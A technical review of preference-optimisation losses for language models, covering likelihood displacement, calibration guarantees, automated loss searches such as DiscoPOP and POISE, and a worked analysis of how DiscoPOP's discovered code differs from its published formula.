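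Agreement on pairs must also extend to whole policies. Yang and colleagues note that this requires the pairs for each prompt to link all its answers into one connected graph. In the opening example, no pair links answer C to A or B, so the loss determines only the ratio of A's probability to B's.

Their method, CPO, adds a margin to the DPO loss. To test it with bad reference models, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it with DPO or CPO on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was between 15% and 17%, and CPO's was between 24% and 28%, so CPO clearly recovered better from the same start. The low DPO scores are weaker evidence for the theory, because the bad reference model was also the starting policy, and a bad start alone could keep the scores low.

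The margin in CPO's formula is γ · (1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)), with γ = 0.25 in the experiments. For answers as improbable as those in the sky question, the margin would be about 4 × 10¹⁷, which would make the rest of the loss negligible. The code presumably normalises the probabilities, for instance per token, and if so the printed loss is not the one used to produce the results.

### Falling probability of the chosen answer

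In policy P, the probability of the chosen answer fell from 0.40 to 0.10 while the loss improved. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It can happen because the loss contains only the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Subtracting the same amount from both log-probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, and the probability removed must go to other answers.

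Because answers share parameters, training a model to prefer answer A over B can shift probability to a third answer, C. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model scores each answer by taking the dot product of a hidden state, a list of numbers computed from the prompt, and a fixed vector for that answer. The vectors are (5, 1) for A, (5, 0) for B and (0, 3) for C. To favour A over B, gradient descent moves the hidden state along the difference between their vectors, (0, 1). Adding (0, 1) to the hidden state raises A's score by 1 and C's by 3, and leaves B's unchanged. The probabilities of A, B and C then go from 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.20, 0.07 and 0.73. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss on (A, B) falls from 0.693 to 0.644. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the win rate against the starting model, counting ties as half, also falls, from 50% to 26%.

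The effect is strong here because A and B have almost the same vector. Subtracting one from the other cancels what they share, and the small remainder happens to point towards C. Razin and colleagues trace displacement in language models to this kind of similarity. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to strengthen its refusal of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

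A fall in the probability of chosen answers is not always harmful. The chosen answer is often only the better of two mediocre ones, so a policy that moves away from both may be moving towards something better. The loss alone doesn't show whether this is happening or whether the policy is heading for something like the collapse in refusals. Logging the log-probability of chosen answers reveals displacement, but judging whether it is harmful requires reading sampled answers.

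Tan offers another explanation, arguing that the DPO gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability π(y_l|x) contains the factor 1/π(y_l|x) and so grows without bound as this probability nears zero. He proposes a loss whose main term is −βρ · exp(−βρ), which is lowest at βρ = 1, and argues that the exponential cancels this growth. In the limit, it cancels the 1/π(y_l|x) factor only when β is at least 1, and at exactly 1 a logarithmic factor remains. For smaller β, the product still grows without bound. This growth is a poor guide to training anyway, because a language model's parameters act on log-probabilities, and the DPO gradient with respect to the rejected answer's log-probability never exceeds β. The new loss won 56.5% and 53.7% of comparisons with DPO on two models, but those wins do not confirm the explanation.

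### When a low loss does guarantee the right order

Statisticians have studied the corresponding problem in classification for decades. A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if, whenever raters are not evenly split, the average loss can approach its minimum only when the scores favour the majority's choice. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) proves that a convex loss is classification-calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there. The logistic, squared, hinge and exponential losses all meet this condition. The slope at zero also matters for DiscoPOP, but this version of the result does not cover it because its loss is not convex.

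For DPO, this score is βρ, so calibration concerns reward accuracy rather than ranking accuracy. The misranked pairs described above can all occur even when the loss is perfectly calibrated.

The classical theory also assumes that a model can set the score of each pair freely. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, drop this assumption and ask what a low loss guarantees within a restricted class of models, measured against the best model in the class. Their negative theorem has three requirements:

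- For every pair and either label, some model in the class ranks the pair correctly.
- The class includes a model that scores all answers equally.
- However small a number ε one picks, there is a pair of distinct answers whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in the class. They call this equicontinuity, though it is not the standard definition.

The proof needs only one pair of the last kind. Take ε = 0.01 and the logistic loss with β = 1. No model in the class can get the loss on this pair below log(1 + exp(−0.01)), or 0.688. A model that scores everything equally has a loss of 0.693, within 0.005 of the best in the class, but its ranking error on this dataset is 100% because a tie counts as an error in the proof. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no bound based on the distance from the best loss in the class can guarantee anything about ranking error. This is consistent with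 the earlier square-root bound on reward accuracy if that bound measures excess loss from the lowest value any function could reach, because the excess here is then 0.693, which is large.

Mohri and Zhong's claim that language models naturally satisfy the equicontinuity condition is doubtful. With a finite vocabulary and a length limit, there are finitely many pairs. For each pair, by the first requirement, some model produces a nonzero difference. The smallest of these differences is above zero, so ε cannot go below it and the requirements contradict each other. The requirements also conflict with the paper's later assumption that a model can multiply its scores by any positive number, since that makes every nonzero difference as large as desired.

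If all available models barely separate two answers, the loss gives little information about which one ranks higher. This hardly matters when the answers mean the same thing, but it matters more when one word, such as "not", reverses the meaning of an otherwise identical text.

Requiring a minimum margin between the scores of the two answers rules out near-ties. Mohri and Zhong prove that if every model in the class separates every pair by at least γ, the excess ranking error under the logistic loss is at most the excess loss divided by βγ, leaving aside correction terms for the limits of the class. With β = 0.1 and γ = 5, a loss 0.02 above the best allows at most 4 percentage points of extra error. They acknowledge that few useful models meet this condition. A model whose scores vary continuously with the prompt must pass through a tie to switch from preferring one answer to preferring the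 other.

Mohri and Zhong describe such a margin as necessary for consistency, but another of their theorems shows, without one, that a loss near zero implies a perfect ranking on a finite dataset with no conflicting labels. A pair with a negative margin has a loss above log 2, so if the average loss over 1,000 pairs is below 0.00069, no pair can have a negative margin. This is again a guarantee about reward accuracy on the training pairs. Human labels often conflict, and pushing the loss that low on noisy data would mostly mean memorising the noise.

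### Margins that depend on the answers

Since a strict margin is impractical, Mohri and Zhong build one into the loss by replacing βρ with βρ minus a target. For the exponential loss a fixed target achieves nothing, because it multiplies the whole loss by a constant and so, by the test of sameness, leaves the objective as it was. For the logistic loss it keeps the gradient strong for longer. Their proposal, SA-DPO (structure-aware DPO), sets the target by how different the two answers are:

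log(1 + exp(−(βρ − τ · Δ(y_w, y_l))))

Here Δ is a distance between the answers, such as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning). The constant τ sets the scale and is unrelated to DiscoPOP's τ. The aim is to require a clear preference between answers that differ in substance, but only a slight one between paraphrases.

SA-DPO relaxes the target for paraphrases relative to a method like SimPO, which sets one target for all pairs, but not relative to DPO, because DPO's target is already zero and SA-DPO's is never lower. This makes one of the paper's experiments hard to interpret. On 100 pairs of near-identical answers, DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 with a scaled margin of about 1.7, while SA-DPO reached 0.003 with a scaled margin of about 6.3. SA-DPO therefore learned a much stronger preference between texts that mean the same thing,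 although Mohri and Zhong present the result as SA-DPO correctly relaxing its target. The two losses are nearly identical when Δ is small, so differences in the training settings may explain some of the gap.

The gains on ordinary preference data were modest, except on the hardest pairs. The table shows the ranking accuracy that Mohri and Zhong report for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, averaged over five runs.

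| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers differ clearly in meaning | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Answers are similar | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a different dataset, SA-DPO led DPO by about 2 points on both similar and dissimilar answers. Its generated answers beat DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons judged by PairRM, a small model trained to compare answers.

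These accuracies may not measure how often the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability. In the paper's theory, the score for DPO is the log-ratio to the reference model, which would make them reward accuracies. They also seem too high to be based on the policy's probabilities alone, since Yuan and colleagues found only 55.9% of pairs in the right absolute order after DPO training with the same base model and dataset.

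Mohri and Zhong also argue that losses which rise more steeply for misranked pairs give better guarantees when a model cannot produce large score differences. In their test with a target of 1, final accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for the squared loss and 99.7% for a cubed hinge loss. The 99.7% almost certainly reflects fit to the training pairs, because the data were human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, and reward models usually match only 60–75% of such choices on new pairs. Cubing the error also gives mislabelled pairs enormous influence, which is a drawback when perhaps a quarter of the labels are disputable.

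### What a correct ranking leaves out

Policy P ranks A above B and has perfect ranking accuracy and perfect reward accuracy on its one labelled pair. It still gives the worst answer, which is outside that pair, 89% of the time. No guarantee that covers only the labelled pairs can rule this out.

A deployed model generates one token at a time and never chooses between two finished answers. A slightly different opening can lead to a text that resembles neither. The share of pairs in the right absolute order therefore reflects a model's behaviour in use less directly than Yuan and colleagues say, though more closely than reward accuracy does. In the sky question, the two answers together have a probability of about six in a billion billion under the policy, so their order is almost no direct evidence of what a user will read. It is informative only if whatever made one answer more probable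 than the other also improves the answers the policy does generate.

In the run that Chen and colleagues followed, a lower preference loss went with better answers early in training but not later. Detecting this change requires sampling answers from the policy and judging them, and the judge's biases can affect the result.

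## How automated search chooses a loss

A model's answers can get worse even as its preference loss falls, so some researchers choose the loss by how well the trained model performs. Their search has two loops. The inner loop runs ordinary preference training with one candidate loss. The outer loop scores the trained model and uses the result to propose the next candidate.

In the version that Lu and colleagues used, the outer loop looks for the loss f that maximises

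average of S(π_f), where π_f = Train(f; π_ref, D, β, h)

Train starts from the reference model π_ref and lowers the average of f over the preference pairs D. The settings h include the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates. S is the search score, which is averaged over random variation between runs in the order of the data, the sampled answers and the judge's ratings. The search changes only f and keeps everything after the semicolon fixed, along with the judge and the questions used to compute S.

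The outer loop needs only the value of S, not its gradient, so S can be a judge's rating or a win rate. The choice of f then depends directly on a metric, even though each inner run still minimises a surrogate. A mismatch can reappear if S differs from what developers want, or if someone later uses the loss in settings that differ from those fixed during the search. Each value of S also requires a training run, which is a strong reason to use short runs, small models and quick tests.

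### The DiscoPOP search

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 write each candidate loss as a function in PyTorch, a neural-network library. For each preference pair, the function took the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the policy and the reference model, and had to return one loss value. The prompt included the code for DPO as an example, gave β as 0.05 and allowed extra constants. It also listed the scores of four known losses: 7.888 for the logistic loss, 7.881 for the hinge loss, 7.840 for the squared loss and 7.603 for KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), which treats the chosen and rejected answers separately. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a name and the code. It then received that candidate's score and a request for the next one.

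The paper describes a search over functions f(βρ), but the interface also let candidates use the margin without multiplying it by β, or compare the policy's two log-probabilities directly. GPT-4 wrote candidates of both kinds, and DiscoPOP's code uses the unscaled margin in one place.

Lu and colleagues used every valid candidate loss to train the same model, a fine-tuned version of Google's open 7-billion-parameter model Gemma. Each run made two passes through about 7,000 preference pairs, or roughly 100 updates, and took half an hour on eight GPUs. Training with about 100 candidates therefore took about 400 GPU-hours, not counting the judging.

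The search scored each candidate on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with two turns each, so a score averages 160 ratings. Every score in the published log of one search run is consistent with a single set of 160 ratings, so each candidate was apparently trained and tested once. DPO's lead over the hinge loss was equivalent to one rating point on one answer.

The log contains 18 proposals. Four failed the unit tests, and only one of the 14 that were trained beat DPO. It scored 7.941 and multiplies the DPO loss by 0.9 for most pairs and by 0.45 for pairs with a negative margin, on the theory that these may be labelling errors. GPT-4 reached it through an earlier candidate that was supposed to give more weight to recent decisions, but whose code weighted pairs by their position in the batch, which is arbitrary. With two pairs per GPU, the weights were 0.47 and 0.53, so the earlier candidate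 was close to DPO at half the scale. It scored 7.872, and GPT-4 took this as a sign that weighting helped.

Poor reasoning would matter less if the score reliably separated good candidates from bad ones. The first candidate in the log suggests that it does not. This candidate is the DPO loss with 0.1 subtracted from the margin:

log(1 + exp(−0.05 · (ρ − 0.1)))

The candidate loss's gradient differs from DPO's by less than 0.5% on any pair, so the two losses should train practically the same model. Yet the candidate scored 7.709 and DPO scored 7.888. Nearly all of this 0.18 gap must be chance, and the gap is about twice the margin by which the best loss in the search beat DPO. GPT-4 also misread the result, writing that the candidate had outperformed the hinge and squared losses when it had scored lower than both.

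GPT-4 does get some useful information from the scores. In a smaller trial, Lu and colleagues had it propose losses for image classification, and its proposals were worse when they withheld the scores of earlier ones.

### What the unit tests let through

Three of the four rejected candidates returned an output of the wrong shape, and the fourth returned no value. None of the printed errors concerns what a model would learn from a loss, and at least three defective losses were used in training.

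One candidate was an attempt at label smoothing, which trains a model towards a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100% that the chosen answer is better. GPT-4's code added a second term that pushed the margin down. With both terms, the loss is lowest at βρ = log(0.45/0.55), or about −0.2. Training would therefore start by lowering the margin and end with a model that favours the rejected answer slightly more than the reference model does. This candidate scored 6.425, the lowest in the log. GPT-4 wrote that label smoothing might not suit preference training, although the fault was in the code.

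Another candidate, which scored 7.519, subtracted a margin that depended on the confidence of both the policy and the reference model. On every pair where both models favoured the chosen answer, the subtraction cancelled the whole margin and left no gradient. The last candidate in the log, which scored 7.331, multiplied a logistic loss by how far the policy had moved from the reference model. That distance is zero before training, so the loss starts at its minimum of zero and the starting model is already optimal, apart from rounding errors.

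All three scored too low to make the list of best losses, but it took about four GPU-hours each to expose errors that a calculation on a few made-up pairs would have caught. An error that lowered the score less could have gone undetected.

Later searches run more tests on candidate losses before training. *AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write preference losses for routing and scheduling problems, where the solution with the lower objective value is preferred. Each candidate had to run within a time limit, give finite gradients and behave the same when all objective values were rescaled. Its gradients also had to change sign when the two solutions in a pair were swapped. As described, this last check would also pass a loss that always favours the worse solution, because swapping reverses its gradients too, though the software may test the direction separately.

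POISE, the system Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, checks for a different error, a mismatch between an algorithm's description and its code. A language model first describes a new training algorithm and then implements it. Before the full evaluation, the system compares the two and revises the code if they clearly disagree. DiscoPOP's search had no separate description to compare with the code, because the code itself was the proposal.

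### Other ways to search

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* did without a language model and represented the loss by small neural networks. In one version, a network replaces the logarithm in the margin with another increasing function, written φ⁻¹:

φ⁻¹(π(y_w)) − φ⁻¹(π_ref(y_w)) − φ⁻¹(π(y_l)) + φ⁻¹(π_ref(y_l))

If φ⁻¹ is the logarithm, this is the ordinary margin. Other choices of φ⁻¹ correspond to replacing RLHF's KL penalty with a different measure of distance from the reference model, defined by a mirror map. A second network can replace the logistic function applied to the margin. Another version of the search drops the reference model and adds a term for imitating good answers.

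An evolution strategy tuned the networks. At each step it drew 128 random changes to their weights and applied each change and its opposite, which gave 256 losses. It trained a simulated robot with each loss, then shifted the weights towards the changes that had raised the robots' reward. In the main task, a four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn to walk without using one of its legs, from 1,280 pairs of recorded walks. The simulator supplies a true reward for this task, so the search could score each loss without a judge.

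POISE starts from GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Xia and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose changes to GRPO, and tested 63 variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. To guide the search, they scored each variant by its weighted average over six mathematics benchmarks.

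In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite parts of three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for control tasks such as simulated walking and driving. To save computation, the search tested the candidate algorithms in stages. Every candidate trained for 50,000 steps with one random seed. Promising ones trained for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the best five for a million steps with three. This took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for testing all 230 candidates at full length.

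The table compares the five searches.

| Search | Search score | Final test | Measured transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (DiscoPOP) | MT-Bench, one run per candidate | AlpacaEval, summaries and film reviews | Ahead of DPO on AlpacaEval, about level on summaries |
| *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* | True reward of a simulated robot | AlpacaEval with 7-billion-parameter language models | Searched losses matched a known loss or did poorly |
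| Xia and colleagues (POISE) | Weighted average of six mathematics benchmarks | The same average | None measured |
| Gu and colleagues (AutoPref) | Solution cost after short training | Solution cost after full training, at three problem sizes | Best preference-based method in all 12 settings |
| Li and colleagues (RLDiscover) | Reward after runs of increasing length | Reward after a million steps, also used to choose among five finalists | Three of four programs improved most unseen tasks |

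### From the search score to the real goal

In the DiscoPOP search, even two tests of open-ended conversation ranked the losses differently. The loss with the highest MT-Bench score did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven listed discoveries on MT-Bench but did better than DPO on AlpacaEval, and Lu and colleagues singled it out after seeing such results. A search that scored losses by reward accuracy on held-out pairs would need no generated answers or judge, but it would probably have missed DiscoPOP, which had the lowest reward accuracy of the four losses that Lu and colleagues plotted.

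The robot search scored losses more accurately, but on a task further from language modelling. With 30% of the labels reversed, the best loss in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* reached a reward of 3,417 on the robot task, compared with 1,519 for DPO and 2,049 for plain imitation. The losses found by the search gave no such gain on language models. Those that kept the logistic function converged on an existing loss, contrastive preference optimisation (unrelated to the CPO of Yang and colleagues), and performed about as well as it did. Those that replaced the logistic function with a learned one performed poorly.

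The paper suggests two reasons. The recorded walks covered most situations the robot could meet, so optimising a loss strongly on them carried little risk, whereas preference pairs cover only a tiny part of what a language model might write. The learned functions had also received only log-probabilities between −14 and −8, and they behaved irregularly outside that range. In the sky question, the policy gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −41.

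The discovered losses kept raising the chosen answer's probability after it had exceeded the rejected answer's, and an imitation term helped when labels were unreliable. The researchers used both findings to design a loss by hand, TA-MPO, which shifts gradually from imitation to SimPO during training. Its best version had the highest win rate in all three language-model experiments and the highest length-controlled win rate in two.

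But the simulator was a poor guide to scheduling the shift to SimPO. The researchers tried three schedules. On all four robot datasets, the one that moved to SimPO with the square of training time did best and the one that switched late and quickly did worst. The order was reversed on language models in all three experiments, with and without length control, so a search that picked the schedule by robot reward would have picked the worst of the three for language models.

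Xia and colleagues scored candidates on the kind of problem they cared about, but they used the same score as their final test. They call the results held-out because the benchmark problems were not in the training data, but the search had used those benchmarks to choose which variants to develop. The best variant scored 52.5, compared with 47.8 for GRPO. AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, accounts for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained (before rounding). The share of its problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, a difference of five problems. Testing both methods on new competition problems would show how much of the gain is real.

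In the same work, the results depended heavily on what the researchers asked for. When Xia and colleagues told the system to favour shorter answers without losing accuracy, six of ten new variants produced shorter answers. The best of these reduced the average length by 29% and still scored 3.9 points above GRPO.

### From short runs to long ones

The difference between training during the search and training afterwards hardly affected the DiscoPOP search, because each candidate was trained in the same way as the models in the AlpacaEval comparison. In the image-classification trial, Lu and colleagues trained networks for 5 epochs during the search, then used the best discovered losses to train networks for 100 epochs, including networks of other designs. These losses still outperformed the standard one.

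Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a short run can be enough to choose a loss. Some losses speed up early learning and then stop helping, so they used each candidate to train two networks briefly, one starting from random weights and one already partly trained. They scored each candidate by its average improvement in solutions over an existing preference loss under the same conditions. They then fixed the winning losses and used them to train new networks in full. These losses beat the hand-designed ones in all 12 settings. On delivery routes with 1,000 customers, their solutions were 3.4% worse than the reference solver's, compared with 7.0% for the best hand-designed preference loss. On the largest job-shop scheduling problems, the figures were 7.64% and 7.70%. These results show that the winning losses held up in long runs, but not whether the short runs eliminated a better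 one.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their 50,000-step stage can discard algorithms that start slowly and finish well. They compared the staged search with searches that used a single run length and about the same total computation. On four tasks with one algorithm family, the staged search beat the short-run search by 7.1% and the full-length search by 10.7%, since the full-length search could test only 13 candidates. The single-length searches also lacked other parts of the method, so staging may not explain the whole difference. With a second family, full-length testing did better than staging on both tasks.

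Scores can vary widely by chance, even in full-length runs. In one robot-arm task, the same program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three such runs that differed only in their random seed. Li and colleagues used at least three seeds for their reported scores, but they took the winner's reported result from the same three seeds they had used to rank the five finalists. The size of the gains also depended heavily on the starting program. For the family with results from both starting points, the median improvement was 39.8% over the team's own implementation on 17 tasks, but only 2.6% over stronger open-source versions on nine of those tasks.

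### From small models to large ones

There is little evidence on whether losses found by search transfer to larger models. Lu and colleagues searched with a 7-billion-parameter model and tested the losses on that model and on the much smaller GPT-2. Xia and colleagues used a single 1.5-billion-parameter model and say that transfer to other models and tasks remains to be established. Neither group trained a larger model with the losses it found. AutoPref's held-out sizes are numbers of cities or jobs, so its success on larger problems is little evidence that its losses would work for larger networks.

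A loss found by automated search could plausibly fail at another scale. The search tests each function only on the margins that arise during its own runs, so the function's shape at other margins does not affect its score. If a larger model, longer answers or more training produced larger margins, the loss would operate where nobody had tested it. This risk is smaller for the logistic loss, whose shape is simple and well understood at every margin. Researchers could easily check for the problem by recording the range of margins in the search and comparing it with the range in the new run.

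### From one value of β to all

The DiscoPOP search trained every candidate loss at β = 0.05, so it could not distinguish β from a constant. One of the losses that Lu and colleagues list among their best contains no β, and nothing in the search penalised the omission. Another candidate, which GPT-4 called a temperature-scaled logistic loss, divided the margin by 2, which makes it equivalent to DPO at β = 0.025.

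The fixed β also affects comparisons between losses. One discovered loss, an equal mix of the logistic and exponential losses, regularises about as strongly at β = 0.05 as DPO does at β = 0.083, as measured by Tang and colleagues' ratio of curvature to slope. If it beat DPO when both used β = 0.05, DPO might have done equally well at 0.083. Lu and colleagues did not run that comparison in the dialogue task. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* made a stricter comparison in its robot experiments, using the best hyperparameters for each existing loss on each dataset but keeping those of the searched losses fixed.

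Li and colleagues found that a constant fitted to one task can hurt performance on another. They tested four winning programs, each on eight walking and running tasks not used in its search. Three programs improved performance on six or seven of the eight tasks. The fourth improved it on only two and lowered the average score, which the researchers attribute to its schedules changing at fixed step counts. Programs whose schedules depended on the fraction of the run completed adapted better.

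The only test of DiscoPOP across values of β used GPT-2 and film reviews, with code that Lu and colleagues had changed since the search. Training worked for β between 0.025 and 1. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews when the task was to write positive ones. At 2.5 and 5, the loss spiked and training collapsed. Lu and colleagues think these failures probably occurred because the search used only β = 0.05.

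## DiscoPOP: the loss that was searched and the loss that was published

DiscoPOP began as a short PyTorch function that GPT-4 wrote and named the log ratio modulated loss (LRML). The search scored it only at β = 0.05. Lu and colleagues later changed the code for an experiment that varied β, and the formula in their paper describes the changed version. The two versions are identical only at β = 0.05, and at some other values they start training in opposite directions.

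### Two versions of the gate

Both versions mix DPO's logistic loss with the exponential loss. A gate, which is a weight between 0 and 1, sets the share of the exponential loss. The discovered code computes

(1 − σ(ρ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(ρ) · exp(−βρ)

and the published formula is

(1 − σ(βρ/τ)) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + σ(βρ/τ) · exp(−βρ), with τ = 0.05.

The two versions differ only in the gate. In both, the gate is 0.5 at the start of training, approaches 1 for large positive margins and approaches 0 for large negative ones. In the code, it depends on the margin alone, so a margin of 3 always gives a weight of 0.95. In the formula, it also depends on β, so the same margin gives 0.65 at β = 0.01 and practically 1 at β = 0.5.

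In an appendix, Lu and colleagues print GPT-4's code for all seven losses in their catalogue. They explain that five of them use the margin in some calculation without first multiplying it by β. DiscoPOP does this in its gate, three others do it when computing batch statistics such as the margins' mean or variance, and one contains no β. Of the remaining two, one always multiplies the margin by β, and the other uses the bare margin only to check its sign, which β cannot change.

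Lu and colleagues rewrote the five losses by replacing the bare margin ρ with βρ/τ. They set τ to 0.05, the value of β used in the search, so the losses are unchanged when β is 0.05. They did not tune τ or compare it with other values.

At any other β, the two versions fail the test of sameness given earlier. Both approach zero as the margin grows, so they cannot differ by an added constant. Both equal 0.847 (the average of log 2 and 1) at a margin of zero, so one cannot be a multiple of the other unless the multiple is 1. To pass the test, they would therefore have to be equal at every margin. Because the exponential loss is always larger than the logistic loss, the gates would also have to be equal at every margin, which happens only when β = τ.

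### The slope at the start of training

At the start of training every margin is zero, so the slope of the loss at ρ = 0 determines which way the first update pushes. Write g for the gate, L for the logistic loss and E for the exponential loss, with a prime for the slope with respect to ρ. The slope of the mixture is

g′ · (E − L) + (1 − g) · L′ + g · E′

At ρ = 0, the gate is 1/2, L is log 2 (0.6931) and E is 1, so E − L is 0.3069. The slopes L′ and E′ are −β/2 and −β, so the last two terms add up to −β/4 − β/2, or −0.75β, in both versions.

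The versions differ in g′. A sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so g′ is 0.25 in the code. In the formula it is 0.25 · β/0.05, or 5β. This gives

- discovered code: 0.25 · 0.3069 − 0.75β = 0.0767 − 0.75β
- published formula: 5β · 0.3069 − 0.75β = 0.784β

The table compares the slopes at three values of β with DPO's slope of −β/2. The slopes are calculated from the printed expressions, not measured in training runs.

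| β | Discovered code | Published formula | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.039 | 0.039 | −0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.078 | −0.050 |
| 0.5 | −0.298 | 0.392 | −0.250 |

Gradient descent moves against the slope, so DPO's first step raises the average margin because its slope is negative. DiscoPOP's slope at β = 0.05 is positive, so its first step lowers the average margin and moves the policy towards the rejected answers. Since all pairs start with the same margin, DiscoPOP's first gradient is exactly opposite to DPO's on the same batch and about one and a half times as large.

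At β = 0.5, the code version of DiscoPOP initially raises the margin, as DPO does, while the published formula lowers it. The initial slope of the code's loss changes sign at β = 0.102, whereas the formula's is positive at every β. Lu and colleagues mention "negative gradients" at ρ = 0, where their formula's slope is positive, so they may have meant the direction in which training pushes the margin.

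The DiscoPOP loss at first discourages the preferred answer because, as the margin rises through zero, the gate shifts weight from the logistic loss, which is about 0.69, to the exponential loss, which is about 1. For a while this shift raises the total faster than the growing margin lowers the two components. Once the gate is almost fully open, little weight is left to shift, and the loss follows the exponential component down towards zero, so DiscoPOP still rewards large positive margins.

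At β = 0.05, the DiscoPOP loss is 0.847 before training, when the margin is 0. It dips to 0.786 at a margin of −2.37, and the bump on the other side of 0 peaks at 0.878 at a margin of 1.44. A pair's margin has to reach about 4.8 before its loss is lower than at the bottom of the dip. The sky question, with its margin of 3, has a DiscoPOP loss of 0.849, slightly higher than before training. Its DPO loss at the same β has fallen from 0.693 to 0.621.

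Training at β = 0.05 still works, probably because the bump is easy to cross. For an answer of a hundred tokens, a change of 1.44 in the margin is only about 0.014 per token. An update made for one pair also changes the margins of others and can push them past the bump. Beyond it, the loss slopes downward, so training keeps raising their margins. Pairs that stay in the dip at a negative margin count as failures in reward accuracy, which may help explain DiscoPOP's low score on that measure.

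### What β does to each version

In the published formula, β and ρ appear only as the product βρ, so changing β only stretches or compresses the curve horizontally. In the discovered code, β affects the two components but not the gate, so changing it changes the curve's shape. The next table gives the margins at the bottom of the dip and the top of the bump, again calculated from the two expressions.

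| β | Code: dip | Code: bump | Formula: dip | Formula: bump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.1 | 3.4 | −11.9 | 7.2 |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | −2.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.1 | −1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | none | none | −0.2 | 0.1 |

At β = 0.1, the code's dip is only 0.005 deep, compared with 0.061 for the formula. As β increases, the code's dip disappears just below 0.11, and above that the code's loss slopes downward everywhere, as DPO's does. The formula keeps its dip at every β, but at high β the dip lies in a narrow strip around zero, where training begins. Lu and colleagues write that DiscoPOP takes the form of the DPO loss when β is high, and the formula does look that way on a plot that runs from −20 to 40.

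The code has a different problem when β is above 1. On a badly misranked pair, its gate shrinks roughly as exp(ρ) while the exponential loss grows as exp(−βρ), so their product grows exponentially as the margin falls. With β = 5 and a margin of −3, the code gives a loss of about 155,000 and the formula gives 15. The formula avoids this because its gate also depends on β and always shrinks much faster than the exponential loss grows.

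At moderate values of β, the versions differ mainly near zero. For the sky question at β = 0.1, the code gives 0.732 and the formula 0.740. The two versions could therefore produce similar models despite opposite first steps, if most pairs soon move away from zero. Lu and colleagues report no runs that compare the two versions at the same β, so the size of the effect on a trained model is unknown.

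### Was the rewriting justified?

Lu and colleagues justify the change by arguing that β should control only how close the policy stays to the reference model, which requires multiplying the margin by β before doing anything else with it. Otherwise the loss changes shape as β changes, and training might collapse or fail to converge. They suggest requiring the language model to follow this rule in future searches.

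The reason is a good one for their experiment, which was meant to compare DiscoPOP with DPO at several strengths of regularisation. With both the formula and DPO, doubling β halves the margin at which any given feature of the loss occurs. With the discovered code, a sweep over β would have changed both the strength of regularisation and the shape of the loss, making differences in results hard to interpret. The explosion above β = 1 also shows that their worry about collapse was realistic.

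But the search tested the loss at only one value of β, and many formulas agree at that value. The discovered code and the published formula extend the loss to other values in different ways, and a gate of σ(τρ/β) would be a third way, equally consistent with every search score. Choosing between them takes theory or new experiments. Lu and colleagues chose on theoretical grounds, so results for their formula at other values of β are evidence about a loss that they partly designed. Results for the unchanged code at β = 0.5 would also be evidence about something other than what the search tested, though to a lesser degree, because GPT-4 wrote that code but the search never scored it at that setting.

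As a side effect, the choice also preserved the dip at every β. The search gives little reason to think the dip is useful. An equal mix of the same two components, which has no dip, scored 7.925 in the search against DiscoPOP's 7.916, a difference far too small to be meaningful. Lu and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that the non-convex shape might help by creating a kind of curriculum or by adding randomness to training.

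The DiscoPOP paper's conclusion describes β as having taken on a second role in the best loss, where it affects both the function's behaviour and the KL penalty. The paper proposes separate parameters that could each be tuned. Its description of β fits the discovered code better than the formula, in which β has only one role. Using separate parameters is also the better solution. The formula already has a second parameter, τ, which would be worth varying to find out whether the position of the gate matters.

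### The film-review experiment

Lu and colleagues needed the rewritten code for one experiment, in which they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. They started from a version already fine-tuned on IMDb reviews and used the first two to eight tokens of a review as prompts. They trained for three epochs at each of nine values of β between 0.01 and 5, and a separate sentiment classifier then scored the completed reviews. For each trained model, they reported the average score, or reward, and the KL divergence from the reference model. A good loss produces a model with high reward and low divergence.

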